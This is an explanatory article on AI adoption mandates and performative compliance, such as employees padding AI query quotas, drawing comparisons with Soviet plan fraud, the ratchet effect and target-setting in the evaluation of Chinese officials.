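# Orders to Adopt AI, Compliance for Show, and Reporting under AI Safety Laws

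## What adoption mandates and performative compliance are

Since 2025 many companies and government departments have ordered their staff to use artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them track how much each person uses it. For example, a Chinese maker of medical devices told about 5,000 employees in sales, research, technical support and administration to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month or face a warning and then a fine. Usage jumped, but when Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs for *When Less Is More*, they found that 31 percent of the queries were repeats or unrelated to the job. When branches of the company later halved the target, queries fell by about 30 percent, but the number of new, work-related ones barely changed.

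### Terms

An *adoption mandate* is an order from the leaders of a government or company that the people under them must use AI, often with a target or a deadline. Some mandates are loose. In a message about the GenAI.mil platform, reproduced by Joint Base San Antonio, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that he expected "every member of the department to log in, learn it" and make it part of the working day. Other mandates set a quantity. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that some employers require workers to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write and that suppliers bill by.

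Queries, logins, tokens and hours are *usage metrics*, which count AI activity, not results. The Pentagon's figures are an example. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil grew by that much in six months. The increase is good evidence that people found the platform and opened it, but it shows almost nothing about what they did there.

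*Performative compliance* means making an order look fulfilled without doing what it was meant to achieve. An employee told to send forty queries a month can do this without lying, by pasting the same question into the assistant forty times on the last day. Other cases involve lies. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on Chinese companies that include AI use in performance reviews, describes employers who have staff invent AI achievements, and employees who can get their plans approved only by claiming that AI produced work they did themselves.

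A *symbolic deployment* is the same thing at the scale of a whole system. An organisation installs and announces an AI system, but people use it little, or use it without any change in their work. An example would be a hospital that unveiled an AI triage desk and went on sorting patients as before.

### What a superior can see

A head office that orders its staff to use AI wants better work. Better work is hard to observe, so the office counts queries, which its software does automatically. Employees know which queries helped, but their pay or standing depends on the count. Gong and colleagues relate this to long-standing research on employers who reward one action while hoping for another.

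Suppose an employee has *w* useful queries in a month and can add *f* filler queries. The superior sees only the total, *n* = *w* + *f*, and punishes anyone whose total falls below a target *T*. If filler is less trouble than the punishment, everyone with too few useful queries adds *f* = *T* − *w*, making the total *T* regardless of *w*. With a target of 200, an employee with 20 useful queries and one with 180 both show 200. At the device maker, 12 percent of the employees who used the assistant sent exactly 200 queries, and 95 percent sent no more than 220.

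This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 about monetary policy. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

Superiors sometimes choose to remain ignorant. The device maker's platform stored the full text and time of every query, but headquarters lowered the target without reviewing usage or content. It relied on complaints from the branches that 200 queries took too long.

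Subordinates can also be honestly wrong. Quartz (2026) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which programmers with AI tools believed they had finished their work 20 percent faster but had taken 19 percent longer. METR later found some evidence of a speed-up with newer tools, though it called the signal unreliable. If people misjudge their own output as much as those programmers did, a superior who only asks them whether AI helps will get false reports from truthful staff. Views also differ by rank. Huxiu cites a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees in which 75 percent of company leaders thought the past year's AI adoption had succeeded, compared with 45 percent of employees. The survey doesn't show who was right, but leaders who heard only from other leaders would not have known that employees were less positive.

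### Money, activity, output, benefit

Claims about AI adoption rest on four different measurements. Money is what an organisation spends on licences, computing and training. Activity is what people do with the tools, as measured by usage metrics. Output is the work the organisation finishes, such as reports, repairs, software releases and decided cases. Benefit is what the output is worth to whoever it was for. Any of the first three can rise without an increase in the next.

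Cases where a company spends money on AI but few employees use it are the easiest to find. The device maker built its assistant on the company's own technical documents and customer records and opened it to all non-production staff in March 2025. Only 14.8 percent of them asked it a question in the first month, which led to the order.

The best measurements of the remaining steps come from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save, rose by 180 percent, the number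 of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. Across four large app marketplaces, new apps had multiplied overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to weak links. People still have to review the code, combine it and decide to release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for their attention. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. To illustrate, suppose code *C* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and carry equal weight, so that output is (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If the amount of code then grows without limit while human effort stays at 1, output rises by no more than 26 percent. A large gap between activity and output is therefore weak evidence that people are using AI for show,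 since honest and enthusiastic programmers produce one too.

Activity and benefit can even move in opposite directions. Among the device maker's sales staff, the only employees whose individual results Gong and colleagues could see, monthly sales rose by 7 percent when the query target fell. Filler queries take time that salespeople could use for other things. The choice of measure matters just as much for a country. China's plan to spread AI through its economy aims at 70 percent "penetration" by 2027. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati asks how anyone will know if the plan works, and suggests that productivity per worker would be more telling than the number of robots deployed.

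### Decoupling, and shows for the public

Compliance for show can also be aimed at people outside the organisation, which sociologists have studied for half a century. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many policies, departments and technologies because the society around them considers these proper, whether or not they help. Using a technique that everyone takes for granted makes an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern", which brings funds, support and a better chance of survival.

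Such policies often fit daily work badly, and close inspection would only document the mismatch. Organisations respond by *decoupling*, or separating formal policies from daily practice. They leave activities to professionals whom managers do not watch, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. The arrangement depends on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job and politely overlooks signs to the contrary. A headquarters that has a complete record of its staff's queries but does not open it fits this description well.

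The theory predicts that decoupling will be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan note that a high school graduate is harder to discredit than a car, which customers can inspect. Most of the office work that adoption mandates cover is similarly hard to judge. They also refuse to call decoupling fraud, since people who keep up formal appearances often work hard to make things run, and some of the slack they create protects the real work from a bad rule. An employee who sends filler queries and then does the job the way that works best is arguably helping the company, although the queries make its usage figures wrong.

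In a 2020 article in *World Politics*, the political scientist Iza Ding described a show put on for a different audience, citizens, and called it *performative governance*. Ding studied China's environmental officials. According to Columbia University's summary, these officials face intense public scrutiny over pollution but lack the authority to reduce it, so they offer citizens the language, symbols and gestures of good government. Ding's later book, *The Performative State*, includes comparisons with Vietnam and the United States that extend the claim to democracies, according to New Books Network.

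Despite the similar name, Ding's term differs from performative compliance in its audience. Ding's officials perform for the public, while an employee who submits AI queries to meet a quota performs for a superior. A city that opens an AI service counter may be performing for both. The difference matters in practice because a superior can demand the usage logs, while a citizen normally sees only the counter.

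### The rival explanation: slow learning

Low early benefit also has an innocent explanation. People need time to learn what a new tool is good for, and organisations need longer to rearrange their work around it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow pointed out that measured productivity was growing slowly despite rapid investment in computers, and economists have argued since about how long such gains take to appear. Demirer and colleagues write that their data on app marketplaces cannot show whether the new apps are poor or users have not found them yet. Quartz similarly notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and that agents that work unattended became widely available only in mid-2025.

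Slow learning is also the best argument for adoption mandates. If staff avoid a useful tool because the first weeks with it are tiresome, an order can get them through those weeks, and a year of weak results would then precede the gains. Weak results alone therefore don't prove that compliance is performative.

The two explanations do lead to different expectations, provided that somebody can look beneath the count.

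| Evidence | If compliance is a show | If people are learning slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of usage counts | Most people land just above the target | Light and heavy users, according to their jobs |
| Timing | A rush before the deadline | Use follows the flow of work |
| Content | Repeats, trivia, private questions | Tasks from the job, more demanding as skill grows |
| After the target falls | Filler disappears and useful queries remain | Experiments tail off and useful queries suffer |
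| After several years | Results stay flat however high the count | Results improve, earliest among experienced users |

The device maker provides evidence on every row but the last, and most of it suggests compliance for show. Query activity surged towards the end of each month. When a branch lowered its target to 100, the employees clustered at 200 moved to 100, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90 percent of the drop in volume. But the order also led about 40 percent of the staff to try the assistant for the first time in the two months after it, and most of the staff's queries were about work.

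Useful use stayed steady after the target was lowered, but this does not prove that the original order taught employees nothing, because habits they formed in the first three months would survive a softer rule. Fifteen branches kept the higher target of 200 to the end of 2025, and Gong and colleagues found no significant difference in useful queries between employees under the two rules. This suggests that continued pressure from the higher target was teaching employees little more. The comparison covers six months at most, so assessing returns that take years would require measuring output and benefit directly over a longer period.

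### Orders to adopt and laws that require safety reports

AI safety laws differ from adoption mandates, in which a superior requires activity and hopes for large numbers. Safety laws require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to account for how they assess and limit severe risks. The drafters hope that nothing terrible happens, but nobody can count the disasters that a precaution prevented, so regulators depend heavily on documents. The chief one is the *safety framework*, a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit those risks. More broadly, regulators depend on *compliance reports*, meaning any document in which a regulated developer tells the public or an authority how it met its duties.

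In both cases, the party being judged writes the report. The regulator is arguably in a worse position than the head office. The head office owns the query logs and can read them at any time, whereas a developer's test results and records of internal doubts are on the developer's own systems.

Research on companies' responsible-AI work gives some reason to expect decoupling there. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of the people who do this work. They found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but practitioners often still lack the training and organisational support to do the work well. They call for regulation that puts "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". The studies they reviewed run only to August 2025 and cover responsible-AI work of all kinds,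 including fairness and privacy, so they are indirect evidence about reports on severe risks.

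## How rewarded targets produce false reports: the Soviet plan

For about sixty years, Soviet planners relied on reports that managers wrote about their own results. The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, set priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. Industrial quotas were usually set in roubles at fixed prices, and those for food and timber by weight or volume. Managers' pay and careers depended mostly on *plan fulfilment*, the share of ordered output that an enterprise reported as delivered.

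Some Soviet reports included output that did not exist, added so that a target appeared met. Russians called this practice *pripiski*, or "add-ons", and in English it is called *padding*. Harrison's *pripiski (plan fraud)* (2016) describes it as a kind of accounting fraud specific to Communist command economies. Padding was a crime because plans had the force of law.

### When padding pays

Suppose a manager has a target *T* and falls short of it by *s*. The manager receives a bonus *B* if the report reaches *T*, and nothing otherwise. Hiding the gap takes work, because someone has to forge delivery notes and keep the customer quiet, and each extra missing unit is harder to hide than the one before. Let this concealment cost be *cs*²/2. Inspectors catch the manager with probability *p* and impose a fine *F*. A manager who thinks only of the money will pad when

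*B* > *cs*²/2 + *pF*.

The largest gap worth hiding is therefore *s\** = √(2(*B* − *pF*)/*c*).

If *B* = 100, *c* = 2, *p* = 0.1 and *F* = 300, concealment costs *s*² and the expected fine is 30. Padding is then profitable when *s*² is below 70, or a gap of less than about 8.4 units. A manager who is 5 units short gains 100 − 25 − 30 = 45 by padding. A manager who is 12 units short would lose 74 by padding and does better to admit failure.

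If the bonus doubles to 200, the limit rises to about 13 units. If instead the chance of being caught doubles to 0.2, the limit falls to about 6.3. At a chance of one in three, the expected fine equals the bonus and nobody pads. Missing the monthly plan by one percent typically cost a Soviet factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary.

Some modern evidence on the effect of bonuses comes from a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, cited in Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010). In the survey, 6.6 percent of firms that gave senior executives no performance-related pay had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 percent of firms where such pay made up more than half of the total. Firms that choose large bonuses may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

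Raising the target leaves the limit at 8.4 units but changes how many managers fall within it. Suppose managers' true output follows a bell curve around 100, with about two-thirds of them between 90 and 110. With a target of 90, about 13 percent of managers miss it narrowly enough to pad their reports. With a target of 100, about 30 percent do. With a target of 120, the share drops to 10 percent, because most managers are too far behind for padding to be worthwhile. In this model, a harder plan produces more padding until the target is out of most managers' reach. Most then report failure honestly, unless they find an easier way to hide large gaps.

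The model also leaves out the possibility that managers work harder. In Harrison's version, managers divide their resources between production and deception, and a higher quota increases both. A target that increased padding may therefore also have raised real output.

Reports gather exactly at the target because the bonus is the same at *T* as at *T* + 1, while each unit added to the lie leaves the manager worse off. Each manager who pads adds exactly *s*. In the worked example with a target of 100, reports that would have fallen between 91.6 and 100 pile up at 100, much as the device maker's employees piled up at 200 queries.

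The Soviet records fit this pattern. In 16 cases of false reporting for which Harrison found the claimed figure, the lowest claim was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent. The minimum is weak evidence, since a manager who reported 97 percent had not claimed success and was unlikely to be charged with false reporting. The low median is more informative, because the state paid generously for exceeding the plan and a manager who was lying anyway could have claimed 110 percent.

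### The ratchet effect

Claiming 110 percent of the target would have made the following year harder, because planners used each year's results to set the next year's targets. Raising a target because the previous one was met is called the *ratchet effect*, and it punishes good results. As Weitzman (1980) put it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, an enterprise had to weigh a higher reward now against a more ambitious target later.

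Suppose a factory has a target of 100 units, and its manager earns a bonus of 100 for reaching it plus 2 for each unit above it. The factory can make 110 units this year but, because its machines are wearing out, only 105 next year. If the manager delivers all 110, this year's bonus is 120, but the planners raise next year's target to 110 and the factory falls 5 short. An honest manager then gets nothing in the second year and finishes with 120. A manager who pads the second year's report gains 45, at the costs used above, and finishes with 165. A manager who delivers only 100 this year keeps the target at 100, earns 100 now and 110 next year, and finishes with 210. Holding back therefore pays the manager best, although the country goes without 10 units that the factory could have made.

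Managers also had a reason to understate what their factories could make before the year began, because planners who believed them would set an easy target. A Soviet reform that began in 1971, described in Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model*, tried to remove this incentive. Planners proposed a target and a bonus. The enterprise could then choose a different target, and the promised bonus rose or fell by β for each unit it raised or lowered the target. At the end of the year, each unit above the chosen target added α to the bonus, and each missing unit subtracted γ. The rules required α to be at least 30 percent below β and γ to be at least 30 percent above it.

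Suppose α = 7, β = 10 and γ = 13, and the planners propose a target of 100 with a bonus of 100. A manager who can make 105 units earns the most by truthfully choosing a target of 105, which pays 100 + 50 = 150. Choosing 100 and delivering 105 pays 100 + 35 = 135, and choosing 110 and delivering 105 pays 200 − 65 = 135. When managers are unsure how much they can make, these coefficients lead them to choose the level they have an even chance of reaching.

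Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice. It was designed to correct misleading forecasts, not false reports of output, and its formula assumes that the delivered quantity is known. With the numbers above, a manager who has chosen a target of 105 and falls short still gains 13 for every fictitious unit that nobody detects. The scheme also left some of the ratchet in place. Planners were supposed to fix the terms for five years at a time, which delayed the penalty for good results, but managers could still expect tougher terms in the next plan.

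Economists disagree about how strong the ratchet was. David Granick argued in 1980 that statistics showed Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to good performance. A reply, *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning*, argues that the Soviet sources show the opposite. It adds East German data showing that planners adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, question the conventional view that managers who face a ratchet will produce less than they can.

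Later research suggests that the ratchet effect depends on the relationship between those who set targets and those who must meet them. In experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, workers on performance pay held back substantially, but the effect nearly disappeared when the researchers introduced competition in the labour market. A Soviet factory could not move to a more generous planner. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses annual surveys of senior managers from 2011 to 2019, rejects the idea that ratcheting weakened their incentives. Managers who did well in one year tended to find the next year's target easier, especially where superiors could make credible long-term commitments. A head office that raises its AI targets every quarter would presumably struggle to make such a commitment.

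### Counted and uncounted work

A manager could also meet a target without lying and still deliver something of little use. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out the standard theory of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the simplest version, all tasks draw on the same attention, so an hour spent on one makes the others more tiring. People will do some work without extra pay, and up to that amount they don't mind which task they do.

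Suppose an employee will work ten hours for a fixed wage, and the value of the work is the hours spent on a counted task multiplied by the hours spent on an uncounted one. The employer asks for five hours of each and gets a value of 25. The employer then adds a payment for the counted task. Since only hours on that task earn the extra money, the employee moves all ten hours to it and may even work twelve. The value of the work falls to zero because the uncounted task gets no hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the uncounted task is essential in this way, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no reward for the counted task, even if the employer can measure the counted task well and the employee does not mind risk.

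The strength of the result depends on assuming that attention is fully interchangeable between tasks. If work on the counted task makes the other one easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the reward for the counted task should be larger. Their main illustration is teachers' pay. Supporters of linking pay to test scores expect it to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing in favour of what the tests cover. Who is right depends partly on whether teaching basic skills well also helps with the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest avoiding the problem by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and offering strong rewards only in the first.

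Soviet planners faced this choice in every industry. Nove (1958) discussed it in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*. Economists still use the term "success indicators" for the figures by which superiors judge an enterprise. Plans set in tonnes encouraged factories to make steel sheets, paper and window glass too thick and heavy. If the plan was in roubles, a factory gained by using expensive materials. Transport enterprises with plans in tonne-kilometres gained most by hauling heavy goods over long distances.

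The same incentives discouraged new products. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* says the chemical industry reportedly could not replace its corroding iron pipes with plastic ones, because pipe factories had quotas in tonnes and would have immediately fallen behind if they switched to the lighter product.

Much of this evidence consists of anecdotes. Nove himself called the examples "semi-anecdotal", and the most famous one, a factory that fulfils its plan with a single giant nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) provides firmer support, drawing on interviews with Soviet émigrés about the 1930s and 1940s. According to *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform*, Berliner found that managers hoarded labour, materials and capacity, rushed to finish at the end of each plan period, and made what was easy to produce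 rather than what customers needed. These were reasonable responses to tight output plans and constant supply shortages, and most of them required no false figures.

### What the Soviet archives contain

For decades, outsiders learned about padding mainly from émigrés and the Soviet press. The authorities let only fairly junior staff emigrate, and many of them knew about the frauds secondhand. Censors chose which cases the newspapers could report. Harrison used the confidential records of courts and Party investigators, copies of which are now at the Hoover Institution in California.

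One set of records covers trials held after a secret decree against padding in July 1946. About 160 trials took place between October 1946 and June 1947, and justice ministries sent Moscow summaries of 59 of them. Those 59 trials involved 163 defendants and offences from 1943 to 1947. The other set comes from the Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. It contains 88 proven cases of padding from 1943 to 1962, involving 454 Party members.

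The frauds were often large. Where the size was recorded, the missing output averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the Party cases. The average loss in the Party cases was nearly 1.7 million roubles, when the average monthly wage was between about 570 and 1,000 roubles. The émigrés had described more modest fraud, and several of Berliner's informants said that managers rarely dared to invent a figure outright but often borrowed output from the next month. Both accounts can be true, because small frauds were less likely to reach Moscow.

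Harrison sorts the Party cases by how managers hid the gap. The table goes from the safest method to the riskiest.

| Method | Party cases | Average size, share of a year's plan | Whose silence it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using hidden reserves | 5 | 3% (one case) | People inside the enterprise |
| Reporting unfinished goods as finished | 21 | 7% | Insiders and the buyer |
| Simple fraud, such as passing off poor goods | 15 | 17% | Insiders and a buyer with little to gain |
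| Farm schemes with false receipts or repeated sales | 23 | 18% | Insiders, buyers and usually local officials |

Some cases involved more than one method, and 31 had too little detail to classify. Each average is based on only one to twelve cases, so the averages show a general tendency at most.

Managers hid reserves of stocks, equipment or land from the planners and drew on them when output fell short. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared acreage to exaggerate its yields. Managers could do this without outside help, and every known case came to light because the manager was also breaking other rules and an insider complained.

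**Unfinished goods.** In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had completed its monthly plan, but it did not finish that plan until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to make. The regional Party secretary told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of the September plan, though it did not reach the target until mid-October. In effect the factory was borrowing from its customer and intended to deliver the missing tanks later. The scheme probably collapsed because the factory won third prize in a national production contest, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble.

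**Poor goods.** In the last days of 1960, Chelyabinsk's city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, though the blocks lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. The year before, city officials had shared a bonus of a million roubles for a construction plan that they had illegally reduced and still not properly completed. The future residents had nothing to gain from silence, and their protests made the scandal public.

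**False receipts and repeated sales.** In November 1960 the government of Soviet Ukraine, short of 147,000 tonnes of potatoes, let farms fulfil the plan with certificates for potatoes that they would deliver in spring. In the district of Ovruch the state buying office paid farms 680,000 roubles for 2,000 tonnes of promised potatoes. The farms agreed to pay the much higher retail price if they failed to deliver. In spring they had no potatoes and paid 1.4 million roubles. They lost 720,000 roubles but could show that they had met the plan, and the buying office could show a purchase and a sale. In another district a dozen farms pooled their cash and sent agents to buy dairy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns, then delivered them to the state as new output. Harrison notes that farms, distributors and shops could count the same grain and butter towards their plans several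 times.

### Why buyers and superiors joined in

If a steelworks reports 100 tonnes but delivers 70, the buyer and the factories waiting for the steel are 30 tonnes short. They have good reason to complain, so a manager who pads the figures has to bring them into the scheme.

Harrison gives several reasons why buyers agreed. A buyer usually had to deal with the same supplier again and feared worse treatment after a complaint. If the goods were of poor quality, the buyer might also be unable to prove it. In the farm schemes, the buyer gained directly because a false receipt counted towards the buying office's own plan.

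Managers' superiors shared the credit for fulfilled plans. A regional Party secretary's reputation, for example, depended on whether the region's factories and farms fulfilled theirs. Of the people Party investigators found to be involved in the fraud, about a fifth were the supplier's superiors in the local Party, local government or the ministries, and another 8 percent were buyers. A whistle-blower inside the factory therefore risked complaining to someone who already knew about the fraud, and retaliation was common.

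In the model, accomplices make padding easier by reducing *c*. If they cut it from 2 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the largest gap worth hiding rises from 8.4 to about 16.7 units. This is one reason a plan that looks hopeless for a lone manager might still produce false reports when a whole district works together. But every new member might talk. Harrison infers that there was a best size for a network, because the records contain many cases with one or two people and some with very large groups, but fewer in between than a standard statistical curve would predict. Middle-sized groups might have escaped detection more often, or they might have been less common.

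Superiors also had less selfish reasons to tolerate false reports. Experienced managers were scarce, and all of them had to break some rules to get anything done. A superior who discovered false figures often could not tell whether the manager was a thief or a loyal official trying to rescue a bad plan. In four out of five proven Party cases, the penalty was reassignment to another post or something milder, and penalties had no measurable relationship to the size of the fraud.

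The 1946 campaign was an exception. Between October and January, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people tried and sentenced four to death. Each additional defendant in a case added about five months to the average prison sentence and about a year to the longest, which suggests that judges punished collusion itself. Within months the trials had almost stopped. Harrison cites research on crime showing that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. By that standard the Soviet system was badly designed, because managers were unlikely to be caught and penalties were mild in most years but occasionally harsh, in ways managers could not predict.

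### Equal cheating or the strain of the plan

Western economists who wanted to measure Soviet growth needed to know whether padding changed over time. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 105. If managers add 10 percent in both years, the reports show 110 and 115.5, and the growth rate calculated from them is still the correct 5 percent. If they add 5 percent in the first year and 10 percent in the second, the reports show 105 and 115.5, and growth appears to be 10 percent.

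In 1956 Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating". He saw no reason to think that managers across the whole economy falsified more in one year than in another, so their reports might exaggerate the level of output but probably not its growth rate. Stephen Shenfield argued in 1983 that padding was likely to increase when targets were more ambitious, because more managers fell short of them.

The archives contradict the idea that cheating stayed equal over time. Party cases came in three waves, in 1943–1944, 1947–1952 and 1957–1961, and the last was the largest. Harrison gives two reasons to doubt that the waves simply reflect more policing. Stricter policing should catch more minor offences and lower the average value of a fraud, but the average value rose by more than 10 percent with each extra case in a year. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had not given enough attention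 to warnings about padding in agriculture.

Harrison concludes that Shenfield was on the right track. But the evidence that strain caused the waves is weaker than the evidence that they occurred. Harrison's earlier analysis found no obvious trigger in the economic conditions of the time, and by the late 1950s Soviet growth was unusually steady. That analysis suggests that managers also copied each other. A manager who saw others nearby pad their reports and receive bonuses would conclude that the risk was low and do the same, so padding could spread even if the plan did not change.

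Both explanations fit the largest scandal. In December 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the Party chief of the Ryazan region, made spectacular promises that Khrushchev praised in public, and other regions followed. Farms slaughtered their herds, counted future deliveries as past ones and passed the same meat between regions. A region could fill a gap by buying meat from its neighbours, but not all regions could do this at once. The scheme collapsed in January 1961, Larionov killed himself, and in May the government made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison.

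Harrison argues that the lies may have done less harm than honest obedience. The only way to get closer to the meat target was to kill more animals, which would have left less meat in later years. On this view, a false report can protect people from a bad order, but it also keeps leaders from learning that the order is bad. Ryazan's farms ended up heavily in debt, and many workers stopped turning up because the farms could not pay them.

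### The limits of detected cases

Eighty-eight proven cases in twenty years is a tiny number for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. In the late 1950s the control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year on all subjects and investigated about 1,000. Nobody knows how its staff chose which complaints about padding to pursue. Distance from Moscow mattered, though the reason is unclear. About half of the Party cases came from the fifth of the population living closest to the city, while more than a third of the trials came from the most distant fifth.

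Harrison believes that small frauds were vastly more common than the records suggest, and he makes a rough estimate from surveys of scientists. About 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating data and 34 percent to lesser misconduct, a ratio of 1 to 17. If the ratio was similar among Soviet managers, and a third of major frauds reached the files, then only about one minor fraud in a thousand did. His conclusion is plausible and agrees with what the émigrés remembered, but the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on factory directors and scientists committing major and minor fraud in similar proportions.

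Detected cases are also a poor guide to which methods managers used most. Hidden reserves appear in only five Party cases, possibly because they worked so well. The large farm schemes were much easier to notice because they left unpaid debts and empty shops. The detected cases may therefore exaggerate how large and clumsy the typical fraud was, and how many people it involved.

A declassified CIA paper provides some evidence from outside the criminal records. It compared official claims with the physical output of individual products and found that Soviet industry could not have achieved its overall plans. But the gap does not measure padding, because official growth figures were also too high for other reasons. Statisticians counted some output more than once, and enterprises could charge higher prices for supposedly new products, which made the price increases appear in the figures as real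 growth. A factory could meet its plan in roubles through such price increases while every number in its report was correct.

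## How targets pass down a hierarchy: the evaluation of Chinese officials

China copied the Soviet system of planning in the early 1950s and abandoned most of it after 1978, but its officials still work to targets. Each year the central government announces a goal for economic growth, and provinces, cities, counties and townships announce their own. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out that these goals are now only guidelines. Officials of the party-state, called *cadres*, still take them seriously because their careers depend on how their superiors judge them against the goals.

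### Contracts, vetoes and rankings

Much of what scholars know about the system at its lowest levels comes from fieldwork. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (Edin, 2003) draws on seven months of fieldwork in 12 counties between 1996 and 1999 and some 150 interviews with officials and entrepreneurs. All the counties were in rich coastal areas, where many scholars thought Beijing had lost the most control.

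A township's Party secretary and government head signed contracts with the county above them and were personally responsible for meeting the targets. Separate contracts covered industry, farming, tax, family planning and public order. One township head in Shandong promised industrial output of 700 million yuan, sales of 830 million and profits of 54 million, as well as two investment projects, including a fire-resistant brick plant.

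The county ranked the targets by importance. *Soft* targets counted least. Bonuses depended on *hard* targets, which were mostly economic, and meeting them also helped with political rewards. A township that missed a *veto* target lost credit for everything else it had achieved that year. Family planning and public order were veto targets in every place Edin visited. In one Zhejiang county, a township failed on public order if it had a demonstration by more than 50 people.

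At the end of the year, the county scored its townships and officials and ranked them against each other. One county rated 59 officials excellent, 292 competent, four basically competent and two incompetent. It praised the top 15 percent at a large year-end meeting and shamed the bottom 5 percent. Bonuses also depended on rank. In a southern Jiangsu county in 1995, the leaders of the top township received 8,580 yuan each, compared with about 6,000 yuan for those of a middle-ranking township.

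The best township leaders could also gain a second post at a higher level while keeping their first. For example, the Party secretary of one top-ranked township was also deputy Party secretary of the county. Edin saw the second post as both a reward and a form of supervision, since it gave the county better information about a valuable township and made it easier to collect revenue there.

Edin concluded that the centre's control over local officials had grown during the reform years. The interviews support this well for the places visited, but they could not show how strongly a high ranking affected an official's chances of promotion. Edin left that question to later statistical work.

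### What the contracts leave out

Despite this strong control, local officials ignored some laws that protected villagers. O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, found that officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but disregarded policies that forbade excessive charges and coercion. They traced the difference to the evaluation system. A county can count births and tax receipts, but it is much harder to measure whether officials refrain from coercion. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of counted and uncounted work predicts that officials will favour the tasks that are counted.

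Edin put more of the blame on the centre, arguing that officials neglected the policy of reducing peasants' burdens because it conflicted with the centre's own priorities, and that higher levels could turn a neglected policy into a target when they cared enough. Some did add targets for reducing burdens and complaint letters. But a township leader who loses points for each letter can gain either by treating villagers better or by stopping them from writing, and the county sees fewer letters in both cases. Stopping letters also cuts off leads on official misconduct, 80 percent of which came from letters from the public in one study that Edin cites.

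Vague goals cause a different problem. Leng (2019), in *Distorted Engagement with Ambiguous Goals*, traced it through environmental policy. In the 1990s the central government called for clean cities and clean water without saying how it would measure either. Ambitious city officials built incinerators and wastewater treatment plants, which visitors could see, and neglected sewer pipes, sludge treatment and recycling. The central government learned about the plants through the evaluation system and had few other ways to find out whether the water was cleaner. It gradually made such plants the official targets, so city officials had in effect set the criteria for their own evaluation.

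### How a target grows on the way down

Growth targets rise at each lower level of government. Li and colleagues found that in the five-year plans from 1986 onwards, provinces set targets on average 10 to 30 percent higher than the national one. From 2004 to 2015, cities generally added 2 to 3 percentage points to their province's annual target. In data from three provinces, counties also set higher targets than their cities.

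The table shows one target as it passes down to a township whose output was 1 billion yuan last year. The national figure is the actual target for 2005 to 2011. The provincial and city margins are typical of what Li and colleagues measured in that period, and the last two margins are assumptions for illustration.

| Level | Margin added (points) | Growth target | Extra output this would require of the township |
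|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | – | 8% | 80 million yuan |
| Province | 2 | 10% | 100 million yuan |
| City | 2.5 | 12.5% | 125 million yuan |
| County | 1 (assumed) | 13.5% | 135 million yuan |
| Township | 1 (assumed) | 14.5% | 145 million yuan |

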